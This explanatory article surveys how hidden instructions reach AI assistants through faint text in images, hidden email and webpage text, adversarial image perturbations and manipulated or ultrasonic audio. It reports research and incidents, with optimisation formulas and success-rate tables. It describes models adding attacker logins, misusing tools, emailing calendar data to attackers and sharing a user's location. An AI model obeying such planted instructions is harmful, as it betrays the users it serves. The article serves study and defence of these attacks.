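An attacker doesn't need faint colours or hidden layers if people are unlikely to look at the file containing the instructions. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which AI coding assistants followed instructions in an image file that reviewers of a software change were unlikely to open.

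Users can also miss visible text on a webpage they have open. Besides the Comet attack, Chaikin and Sahib reported one on Fellou, another AI browser, that used plainly visible instructions. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to the page, and the browser sent the page's contents to the model even though the user hadn't asked for a summary. In the demonstration Willison describes, Fellou then opened the user's Gmail account and passed on the title of a recent email. A user who glanced at the page might have spotted the instructions, but the assistant might already have acted by then.

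### InkJect

In July 2026 DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, announced an attack called InkJect that combines faint text with a file the user has no reason to open. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) gives DeepKeep's example of a developer who asks a model to add a simple information page to a website using a public code repository. An image in the repository contains instructions, and the model adds a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker can use. The developer gets the page and sees no sign of anything else.

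DeepKeep used two kinds of image, according to Antipov (2026), *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian report that draws on DeepKeep's own post. The first had white or nearly white text on a white background. In the second, the researchers rotated or distorted the text so that OCR software returned gibberish or nothing. A person may find the distorted text easy to read, but it gets past a security filter that runs OCR on the image and checks the result for suspicious wording. The model still understands the text because it reads the image directly. The user does not see the text because the assistant fetches the image while working.

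The two reports describe the attack's success differently. According to Antipov, all four models DeepKeep tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) carried out the hidden instructions with both kinds of image. Davison says that all four were susceptible but that success rates varied between them. Both accounts can be true if each model followed the instructions at least once and some did so more often than others. Neither report gives a success rate or a number of trials, so InkJect cannot be compared with the COCO results.

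DeepKeep also says that the same models would have refused the command as typed text. If so, training against planted text would not fully carry over to pictures. But DeepKeep sells a remedy, and without the trial numbers it is hard to judge how large the gap is. DeepKeep says it disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both since released newer models.

### What real attackers have used

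Researchers made all the carriers described so far. Attackers have also hidden instructions for AI systems, but the reported cases used text in emails, webpages and documents rather than pictures.

Emails are the best-documented example. In July 2025 Barracuda, which sells email security, reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). In October 2026 it described a phishing campaign that targeted the recipient and the recipient's assistant in the same message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get through spam filters. A password-protected attachment served as bait for the human reader. If the reader ignored the email, the hidden text could still lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate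 or urgent when summarising the inbox.

Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding such text:

- comments in the email's HTML code, which mail programs do not display
- styling that makes text invisible
- Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits that people cannot read
- zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

All of these exploit the same kind of mismatch as a PDF's text layer. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, adds that the hidden content reaches the model only if the assistant's software keeps it when extracting the email. In another of Barracuda's real-world examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority task to its summary, to change a supplier's payment details. Like the sixth problem on Howard's quiz, this task was an extra item in a list the user had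 requested.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports a case in which an assistant obeyed the hidden text or anyone lost money as a result.

An email can also have two versions of its body, one in HTML and one in plain text, and most people see only the HTML. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint said in TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks. He said the unseen version might contain instructions for an AI system, but he did not claim to have found any.

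Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) documents two campaigns that hid text in the code of webpages. The first used a fake documentation page for programming software. Text positioned far off the edge of the screen told AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The page repeated the claim in its metadata, structured information that search engines read but visitors do not see. The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first.

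The cryptocurrency wallet listed on the fake documentation page had received payments, but these are not evidence that an AI agent acted on the hidden text. The payments were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors.

To test whether an agent could make the payment, Zscaler built its own and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had not set a spending limit, which is one of the simplest safeguards. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine in one of the set-ups, but no model did so when it also had the official site to compare.

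In August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned a plaintiff who had hidden instructions to AI systems in a court filing. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that he used white text in a 3-point font to ask any AI that processed the document to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically. SC Media describes the case as the first of its kind known in a US court.

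White text still takes up room on the page, which can reveal it. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that strange white spaces exposed the plaintiff's hidden lines. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that a court's own AI system flagged hidden text asking for only superficial scrutiny of a filing, and that the lawyers were fined $16,000.

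Attackers have good reasons to prefer hidden text to pictures. The model receives the text exactly, without having to make out faint writing, and the method works even on assistants that cannot take images. But the reported cases may overrepresent hidden text, because security companies can search millions of emails and webpages for suspicious wording. Such a search will find an instruction in a page's code but miss the same instruction written faintly in a photograph.

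## How can an image carry an instruction that is not written in it?

An image can also steer a model without containing any text. The attacker changes many pixels by small amounts, choosing each change to make the model more likely to give a particular reply. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation. A photo of a harbour altered this way looks the same, perhaps with a slight grain, and text-recognition software finds no text in it.

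### How small changes add up

At each step of a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. These probabilities change smoothly as the picture changes. If one pixel's brightness goes from 120 to 121, the probability that the next word is "harbour" might go from 0.3100 to 0.3101. Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate, for all the pixels at once, whether to brighten or darken each one to make a chosen word more likely. Typed text can't be adjusted this way, because there is no word halfway between "harbour" and "invoice".

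Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote the attacker's aim as a minimisation. In the notation used earlier for the beach photo, it is:

minimise over δ: L( decoder( text vectors ‖ encoder(x + δ) ), y* )

- x is the original picture, a grid of numbers.
- δ (delta) is the perturbation, a grid of the same size that holds the amount to add to each pixel.
- encoder(x + δ) gives the image vectors for the altered picture.
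- The text vectors come from the user's question. The attacker does not know the question, so likely ones stand in for it, such as a request to describe the image.
- y* is the target text, which the attacker wants the model to produce.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model is unlikely to produce y* and low when it is likely to.

The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only δ, the change added to the image, whereas developers training a model keep the images fixed and adjust the parameters.

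The usual loss adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the target tokens and reverses the sign:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Each p is the probability of one target token, given the question, the picture and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target has three tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.01, the loss is −3 × ln 0.01, or about 13.8, and the chance that the model produces all three is one in a million. If the attacker raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.32 and the chance rises to 73 percent.

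Tiny changes can achieve this because a picture has so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that moving any one of them by one brightness level changes the loss by only 0.00001. If the attacker moves all of them by 8 levels, each in the direction that lowers the loss, the total effect is

150,528 × 8 × 0.00001 ≈ 12

which takes the loss from 13.8 to below 2. Random grain of the same strength would typically change it by about 0.03, because most of the pushes would cancel out. The figures are invented, and in a real model the best direction for each pixel shifts as the picture changes, so attackers repeat the calculation many times.

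Most studies cap the change to any one pixel at a fraction of the brightness scale. Under a cap of 8/255, a pixel with a brightness of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

### The first demonstrations

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried a more direct method, looking for a picture whose image vectors matched the vectors of a written prompt, so that the decoder would receive the equivalent of typed text. This failed because the image encoder and the table that turns words into vectors came from different models, and no picture gave vectors close enough to those of the prompt. Researchers call this mismatch the modality gap. PandaGPT posed a further obstacle because it represents an image as a single vector the size of one token, which has little room for a whole sentence. Even a perfect match would have hidden the instruction poorly, since the vectors would no longer have represented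 the photo and the model could not have answered questions about it.

The researchers therefore aimed at the reply. In a targeted-output attack, the perturbation makes the model open with a text of the attacker's choice, such as the phishing message described earlier. Dialogue poisoning is the researchers' name for the lasting effect described earlier, in which the first reply contains an instruction, w, that stays in the conversation history:

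second reply = model( first question ‖ picture ‖ w ‖ second question )

The attack's success depends on how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of the earlier conversation. In one version, the model's first reply imitates the marker that opens a user's turn, so w appears to come from the user. Products can filter out that marker, so the researchers instead had the model declare that it would always follow w. LLaVA then talked like a pirate in one conversation and like Harry Potter in another, and PandaGPT mentioned Italy in its answers about a sound clip.

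As noted earlier, the researchers had full access to the model's parameters, set no cap on the changes to the image, and used an instruction that was visible in the first reply. They also showed individual examples without success rates and warned that replies vary from run to run. In several pictures, however, the changes covered only an unimportant area and looked like a processing fault. Later researchers have removed some of these limits, though mostly in separate experiments.

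### Slanting the answer without showing the instruction

A fixed reply often reveals the attack because it ignores the user's question. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents images that let the model answer the question but change the tone or slant of the answer. In one example, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a company's share price and asks about its performance. Depending on the perturbation, the model describes the same chart favourably or unfavourably, or adds an advertisement.

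The researchers changed the target text to get this effect. They took many plausible questions about each picture, had ChatGPT answer each with the desired slant, and looked for one perturbation that made all those answers more likely. The instruction need not appear in any reply. They tested 12 goals on 15 pictures and three open models, using questions they had not used to make the perturbations. The table compares some of the results, including some in which the attack did poorly, with what happened when the researchers typed the instruction openly.

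| Goal and model | Unaltered picture | Typed instruction | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone, MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| Negative tone, LLaVA | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| Informal style, InstructBLIP | 7% | 99% | 21% |
| Republican slant, MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| Answer in Spanish, LLaVA | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Advertise an investment, InstructBLIP | 0% | 1% | 49% |

In the last three rows, the altered picture worked better than the typed instruction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some abilities of the underlying language model, and that the perturbation restores them. If so, a model that refuses or fails to follow a written command may still carry it out when given a perturbed image.

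ChatGPT judged about 96 percent of the replies relevant to the picture and the question, so a user would seldom see an obvious mismatch. However, the changes to the pictures were fairly large, capped at 32/255. When the researchers halved the cap, the rate of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44 to 26 percent, compared with 18 percent for an unaltered picture.

### Waiting for a topic to come up

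Dialogue poisoning continued to affect later replies because the instruction stayed in the conversation as text. An image can have a lasting effect without that text, because many products keep an uploaded picture in the model input for the whole conversation. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, used this to build an attack that has no effect until the user raises a chosen topic. For example, a user uploads a photo of a landmark, learns where it is, and chats about other things. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop.

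The perturbation has to serve two aims, so the researchers added two losses together:

total loss = loss(normal answer to the first question) + loss(target reply to the trigger question)

A low total means that the model behaves normally at first and gives the attacker's reply later. While making the perturbation, which they capped at 8/255, Schlarmann and Hein also varied the length of the conversation between the two questions. They counted a success only if the target reply appeared after the trigger question and nothing related to it appeared earlier. An attack without these features failed almost completely after the first exchange. With them, the attack worked on three open models after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, although it was made using conversations of at most eight. It also worked when the questions were reworded. One of the attack's targets was a car that does not exist.

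A product could try to stop this by removing the picture from the model input after the first few replies. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested this defense in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*. The original attack never worked when they hid the picture from the model just before the trigger question. They then made new perturbations that accounted for the removal, which succeeded in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases for the stock recommendation and a political one, and in 40 to 60 percent for car and phone recommendations.

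The picture's influence survived in the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that lets a model avoid recalculating the whole conversation for each new token. The model had calculated the entries for the early replies while it still had access to the picture. When the researchers kept the words of a conversation the same but rebuilt the cache with the unaltered picture, the attack never worked, so the text alone was not enough to trigger the target reply. Some products shorten long conversations by replacing them with a summary. In a simulation of a system that keeps the cache entries for the summary, the attack still succeeded in 89 percent of conversations if the model had access to the picture until it finished the summary. That figure uses the best of three perturbations for each picture and target.

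Dobre and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-12B, with full access to their parameters. They did not test a released product. Rebuilding the cache without the picture removes this route but takes time and memory.

### Making an image on one model and using it on another

Providers of closed models do not publish the parameters, so an attacker cannot calculate how to change each pixel. Attackers usually make the perturbation on open models, called surrogates, and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this effect transfer. It can happen because separately trained encoders often learn to pick out similar features. A perturbation that works on several surrogates is also less likely to depend on features peculiar to one of them.

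Transfer is unreliable, however. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes tests on over 40 models with images meant to make a model answer any harmful request. The images rarely worked on models other than those they were made for. The researchers found partial transfer between models that had started from identical parameters and then received different further training. One explanation they offer is that a picture leaves the attacker so much freedom that the search settles on a solution that works only on one model. If so, keeping a model's parameters secret may give it some protection.

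The choice of what to optimise also affects how often an attack works. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that a model would answer a different question from the one the user typed, such as naming an animal when the user had asked about something else. An older attack that only raised the probability of the target text on one model, much as in 2023, succeeded on other models about 14 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also made the model's internal state resemble the state it would have had if the user had asked the attacker's question about the attacker's picture. They matched these states in the middle layers of the network, where information from the question and the picture comes together. Average success rose to 66 percent.

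That average overstates how well the attack would usually work, because it uses the best surrogate for each target and the attacker knows the user's question in advance. It also combines success rates above 80 percent on several older models with rates of only 13 to 29 percent on Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the six targets. On one set of pictures, perturbations made on unrelated models worked on Qwen2.5-VL about 10 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those made on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. Yang and colleagues did not test closed commercial models.

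### Covert injection against commercial models

In the March 2026 study, Ding and colleagues tested closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and Claude-4.5. They tried to make each model produce a specific sentence. In the captioning task, they asked the model to describe a photo, and the attack was meant to produce a recommendation such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). In the question-answering task, they gave the model a science question with a picture, and the attack was meant to make it answer "None of the above". Each task used 100 images, and the cap was 16/255.

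The researchers worked with three open image encoders instead of a complete model. They altered each photo so that its vectors moved closer to those of the target sentence and to those of a picture of that sentence in white letters on black. The second comparison is between two images, so it avoids the modality gap that had made the direct method fail in 2023. It accounted for most of the effect. Without it, success on GPT-4o in the captioning task fell from 74 to 22 percent, while leaving out the comparison with the sentence itself only reduced it to 70 percent.

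The attack also adds the target sentence to the photo as very faint lettering, within the same cap. Without the lettering, the success rate fell from 74 to 54 percent. The attack therefore combines faint text with perturbation, and the instruction is partly written in the image.

| Target model | Captioning, new attack | Captioning, best earlier attack | Questions, new attack | Questions, best earlier attack |
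|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 42% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 29% | 58% | 12% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 69% | 79% | 42% |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The best earlier attack in each case was M-Attack or FOA-Attack, which other researchers had designed to make a model describe a different scene. Ding and colleagues adapted both to produce a sentence, so the comparison tests them on a task they were not originally designed for. They repeated the captioning test on 1,000 images with three of the models and got 65 percent for GPT-4o, 54 percent for GPT-5 and 73 percent for Gemini-2.5.

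The captioning success rates overstate how closely the replies matched the target sentence. Another language model scored the similarity of each reply to the target from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o's average score over all 100 images was 0.339. Even if all 26 failures scored zero, the 74 successes would average only about 0.46, so many of the replies only partly resembled the target. A looser measure, which compares the reply with a description of the picture of the sentence, gives GPT-4o a success rate of 81 percent. By that measure, a model can count as hijacked if it reports seeing the words but does not obey them.

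The question-answering results are more convincing. On GPT-4o, the average score was 0.82 and the success rate was 82 percent, so the successful replies matched the target almost exactly. The weaker earlier attacks almost never produced "None of the above", so the models were not giving that answer by default.

### How much of this applies to current products?

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photos so that newer closed models would describe a different scene, for example a rusty metal object in water instead of a bird. Their method covers parts of a photo, asks a model about what remains, and uses the changes in its answers to decide where to concentrate the alterations. When they questioned an open model, without querying the target model beforehand, they succeeded in 93 percent of cases on GPT-5, 81 percent on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64 percent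 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Questioning the target itself, 121 times per picture, raised the rates to 97, 85 and 70 percent.

The cap was again 16/255 and the threshold for success a similarity score of 0.3. People who checked 300 of the results agreed with the automatic score 94 percent of the time. But the match was often loose. Even after the target had been queried, only 13 to 22 percent of replies contained all three keywords for the intended scene.

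These pictures change what the model reports seeing and contain no instruction. That is easier than making the model produce a specific sentence, as M-Attack shows. On GPT-5, it succeeded 96 percent of the time in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, where the goal was to make the model describe a different scene, but only 29 percent of the time in Ding and colleagues' captioning test, where the goal was a specific sentence. The tests also differ in other ways, but the gap is large. A high success rate at changing descriptions therefore doesn't measure how often a picture can give a model instructions.

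Claude's apparent resistance can also disappear quickly when a new attack is developed. The new attack changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's description more than three times as often as the best earlier one, which succeeded in only 20 percent of cases. Neither study reports a comparable result for set sentences on that model, so Claude-4.5's low figures are weak evidence about its successors.

Neither study of closed models tested whether a picture could trigger a tool call. Dobre and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered image patches hijacked agents that operate a computer, so a picture could in principle trigger actions as well as words. There is much less evidence that subtler attacks, which slant an answer or take effect only on a certain topic, work on closed models. When Zhang and colleagues tried pictures made on MiniGPT-4 against GPT-4o, positive answers went from 28 to 23 percent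 and negative ones from 5 to 6 percent. Only neutral answers became noticeably more common, rising from 67 to 83 percent. Schlarmann and Hein call attacks on models available only through a provider's interface an open challenge.

Products built on open models are more exposed, because an attacker can download the parameters. Further training by the company may not help much. Schlarmann and Hein made attack images using Qwen3-VL and tested them on two specialised versions of it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. The images worked about as well on these as on the original.

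Preprocessing can also destroy a perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their pictures as JPEG files, positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44 to 23 percent, close to the 18 percent for an unaltered picture. An attacker can prepare for such changes. Yang and colleagues, for example, made perturbations designed to keep working after scaling, rotation and blurring.

Average success rates can also understate the danger because, as Schlarmann and Hein point out, an attacker can make many altered pictures and publish only those that work. If 7 of 100 pictures succeed against a model, the attacker can post just those 7 where many people will see them. Replies vary, so some of the 7 may fail on another day, but the success rate among the published pictures would probably be far higher than 7 percent.

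## How can sound carry an instruction the user does not hear or understand?

An attacker can reach a voice assistant through a recording that the user asks it to process, such as a voice message, podcast or meeting, or through sound in the room during a live conversation. An attacker who has edited a recording controls every detail of it and waits for someone to request a summary. In a live conversation, the sound can come from a television or a nearby phone, but it has to cross the room, pass through the device's microphone and compete with the user's voice.

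A microphone adds together everything that reaches it:

recorded signal = user's voice + attacker's sound + background noise

A microphone records the sum of the sounds that reach it. If three sounds contribute 5, −2 and 1 at some instant, it records 4, as it would for many other combinations. Software can often separate voices by following the signal over time, but the recording contains no labels identifying the speakers. OpenAI's interface for live voice puts incoming sound into a "user audio buffer", so a stranger's words enter the conversation in the user's role.

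### Models that work without a transcript

Older voice products work in stages. One program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, explain that this design adds delay and loses acoustic detail. Newer models take in sound directly. Some convert it into tokens from a fixed list, while others convert it into vectors, as an encoder does with a picture.

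In a staged product, everything that reaches the language model is first converted to text, which the product can display or screen. A model that takes in sound directly doesn't need that text. The app may still show a transcript, but a separate program often produces it. OpenAI tells developers that a different model transcribes the user's speech for its Realtime voice models, and that the transcript is only a "rough guide" to what the voice model understood. The transcript may also arrive after the reply has begun, too late to be checked first.

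The two systems can disagree even without an attacker. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model answered the words actually spoken, "My wifi doesn't work", but the displayed transcript was completely wrong. Others in the thread describe the same fault. A hidden command could therefore affect the voice model without appearing in the transcript. OpenAI also describes using a second request to get a transcript from the voice model itself. That avoids the mismatch, but a recording that can steer the model's replies might steer its transcript too.

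### Altering a recording

The simplest method is to add a spoken sentence to a recording. Anyone who played the recording would hear the sentence, but people often ask for a summary because they don't want to listen. Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested plain speech of this kind on five models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. The user typed a question about a recorded text, and a voice added to the recording asked a different question. The share of attacks that failed differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least robust models.

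AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, is harder to hear. The attack applies adversarial perturbations to sound, as the 2023 attack on PandaGPT did in a few examples. Chen and colleagues had to solve three problems to go further than that.

The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the researchers optimised each recording against 100 different requests, some typed and some spoken, and tested it on 100 others. They also favoured changes that drew the model's attention to the recording. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. Recordings optimised for a single request succeeded only 18 to 65 percent of the time with other requests, although some of them also used the attention technique.

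Models that convert sound into tokens posed another problem. A tiny change in the sound either leaves a token as it was or replaces it with another, so the search has no gradual improvement to follow. Chen and colleagues therefore used a weighted mixture of tokens during the search in place of this abrupt choice. The method did poorly on one model, SpeechGPT, where its success rate ranged from 15 to 42 percent. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 sound tokens, against more than 16,300 in the other two models of this type, and Chen and colleagues think this left too few ways to alter its input.

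The last problem was concealment. Added noise can sound like electronic hiss, so the researchers disguised the changes as room echo. An echo adds delayed, fainter copies of a sound to itself:

new value now = h₀ × value now + h₁ × previous value + h₂ × value before that + …

With weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, a click recorded as 100, 0, 0 becomes 100, 30, 10. The attacker adjusts the weights to steer the model but keeps them close to those of a real room. The title of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is misleading, because these changes are within the range of human hearing. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the signal, rather than human listeners, to judge how well the changes were hidden.

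The researchers tested 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour: reporting that the recording was empty or could not be processed, refusing the user's request, stating a falsehood, giving a phishing link, adopting a persona, and misusing tools. Average success rates on requests not used in the optimisation ranged from 79 to 96 percent, depending on the misbehaviour.

Both ends of that range come from the tool tests, which covered only the three models that could use tools. The 96 percent was for a web search, and the 79 percent was for a two-step attack in which the model read the user's calendar and then emailed the entries to the attacker. The two-step attack succeeded only 59 percent of the time on Voxtral-Mini, because that model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

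### Long recordings and commercial agents

Most of these tests used 15-second recordings. To test longer ones, Chen and colleagues altered only a 15-second stretch of each.

| Length of recording | Success when 15 seconds are altered |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 76% |
| 10 minutes | 58% |

As a recording gets longer, the model's attention is spread over more ordinary sound, which weakens the effect of the altered stretch. Altering 30 seconds of the 10-minute recording, or 5 percent of it, raised the success rate to 89 percent. An attacker who controls the whole file can therefore recover much of the success lost in longer recordings by altering more of the sound, but someone who contributes only a few remarks to a meeting has less opportunity to do this. The test used one small model, Gemma-3n, and one goal, which was to make the model report that it could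 not hear anything. The researchers' hardware could not handle recordings longer than 10 minutes, so an hour-long meeting remains untested.

AudioHijack is a white-box attack, so it needs the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues tried it on three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral that are closely related to open models, but not on ChatGPT's or Gemini's voice modes. For each kind of misbehaviour, they sent each agent 50 recordings that had already worked on an open model.

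| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two agents are commercial versions of the open models the researchers used to make the recordings. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, larger language model, and the recordings succeeded less often on it for every goal. The phishing goal may have transferred worst because a link has to be exact to work. The researchers chose recordings that had already succeeded once, so a newly made recording would succeed less often than the rates in the table.

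Chen and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Mistral did not answer a request for comment from *IEEE Spectrum*, according to Futurism's *The Quiet Place*, while Microsoft issued a statement.

### How a microphone can make ultrasound audible to software

Attacks through the air are older than today's assistants. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave commands to phones and smart speakers using ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear, above about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second).

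An ultrasonic attack works because the microphone creates a new, lower-frequency signal from the ultrasound before the device can filter it out. Without this effect, the device should not record the ultrasound. A filter after the microphone and its amplifier removes high frequencies, and the device then typically samples the signal 44,100 times a second, which by the Nyquist–Shannon theorem limits the recording to frequencies below about 22 kHz.

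An ideal microphone would produce a signal exactly proportional to the air pressure. A real one adds a little distortion, which the researchers modelled as a square:

output = A × s + B × s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are fixed by the hardware. Suppose s consists of two ultrasonic tones, cos a and cos b. Squaring their sum produces, among other terms,

2 × cos a × cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

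The term cos(a − b) is a tone at the difference between the two frequencies. If the tones are 1 kHz apart, the microphone's signal contains a 1 kHz tone that was not in the room and is well within the range of speech. The filter removes the ultrasound and lets the new tone through. Speech is a mixture of many tones, and an attacker can shape ultrasound so that the differences add up to a spoken command. Unlike the aliasing that reveals text in a shrunken picture, the new tones form before any sampling.

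The researchers tested short commands on 16 devices and seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They started a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and operated an Audi's navigation system. The range depended on the hardware, from a few centimetres on several phones to 1.65 metres on an Amazon Echo and 1.75 metres on an iPhone 4s.

The voice assistants of 2017 matched short commands to fixed functions, but a language model can follow long instructions in ordinary language. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to play whole prompts to speech-driven language models at the upper edge of human hearing, mainly to study jailbreaks.

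### Commands injected while the user is speaking

In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker's command overlaps with the user's. They wrote 200 pairs of commands, each with one harmless and one malicious command, turned them into speech and mixed the two voices. They disguised the malicious voice in ten ways. They gave the mixtures to 11 models connected to simulated tools, such as a bank account and a home alarm. Another model judged from the tool calls whose command each model had followed.

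| Disguise | How it is meant to escape notice | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, as in DolphinAttack | Cannot be heard | 81.55% |
| Rapid pulses | Sounds like noise | 75.50% |
| Foreign language | The user does not understand it | 72.36% |
| High frequency | Cannot be heard | 70.55% |
| Dialect | The user does not understand it | 56.18% |
| Noise texture | Sounds like noise | 48.95% |
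| Altered speed | The user does not understand it | 42.32% |
| Scrambled frequencies | Sounds like noise | 32.95% |
| Inverted frequencies | Sounds like noise | 7.59% |
| Whisper | Sounds like noise | 5.77% |

The attacks succeeded 49.37 percent of the time overall and 69.10 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable model. But even Gemini 3 Pro followed only 16 percent of the whispered commands.

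The foreign-language result shows that an attacker does not always need a special signal. Many models can process dozens of languages, while most users understand only a few, so a model can interpret a spoken command that the user doesn't understand. This works only if the attacker correctly guesses which languages the user doesn't know.

Wording affected success, as it did with the faint text in photographs. The researchers tried six ways of introducing the malicious command, with average success rates ranging from 19.72 to 60.79 percent.

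The attacks often kept the models from doing what the user asked. On average, the models completed 75.95 percent of the harmless commands without an attack and 25.22 percent with one. A user who asks for a travel route and doesn't get it has reason to suspect a problem, even after hearing nothing odd. The more the two voices overlapped, the less often the models did what the user wanted, while the attacker's success rate held steady or rose.

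### How did ultrasound reach a model with no microphone?

The 81.55 percent success rate for ultrasound needs scrutiny because the models in this benchmark received audio files, whereas DolphinAttack relies on the microphone to turn ultrasound into speech. An ordinary file sampled at 44.1 kHz cannot hold ultrasound much above the limit of hearing, and speech models commonly work at even lower sampling rates. A product that properly converts a higher-rate file to a lower rate filters out the ultrasound and the payload it carries.

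Liu and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. They may have simulated the microphone's distortion in software, or recorded the ultrasound through a real microphone and used the recordings. Careless conversion to a lower sampling rate could also have shifted the high frequencies into the audible range through aliasing. The models followed the command in four cases out of five, so they must have received something they could decode.

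If the files already contained the recovered speech, the figure shows how often a model obeys a second voice that has reached it, but not whether ultrasound could deliver that voice in a real room. The same doubt applies to the high-frequency method. The other eight methods have an average success rate of 42.7 percent.

Ultrasound is therefore also of little use for attacking recordings. Saving a voice message or video in an ordinary format would remove it, but AudioHijack's changes are in the part of the sound that the file keeps.

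### Playing the attacks aloud

Liu and colleagues also played their attacks through the air, which avoids the problem with the files. In one test they moved the source around the device in steps, half a metre away, and repeated each combination 20 times. Average success fell from 69 percent directly in front to 28 percent at a right angle, although some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time from the side. These averages are not comparable with the benchmark average of 49 percent, because the two tests probably used different mixtures of models. That would explain why the 69 percent is higher, even though sending sound through a room should make an attack harder.

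Distance also weakened the attacks, especially the inaudible ones, but it had less effect on instructions spoken in a foreign language. The researchers tried the foreign-language attack on three further models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it succeeded in 10 of the 12 cases. Each case has only one reported outcome, so the results show that the attack can work across a room but not how reliably.

The most realistic test used a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other apps. While volunteers asked it to check the weather and plan a route, inaudible attacks succeeded about 60 percent of the time. That rate is a better guide to the danger of ultrasound than the benchmark's 81.55 percent, because a real microphone had to pick up the sound. In a separate case study, the phone texted the attacker a link to its user's live location. Liu and colleagues reported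 their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not say that either confirmed or fixed the problem.

### Does better hearing make a model more vulnerable?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models with better perception are more sensitive to hidden commands. Without an attack, Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable model, completed 93 percent of users' commands, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the least vulnerable, completed only 42 percent. A model that fails most ordinary requests will also fail many malicious ones, and the researchers warn against mistaking such failures for security.

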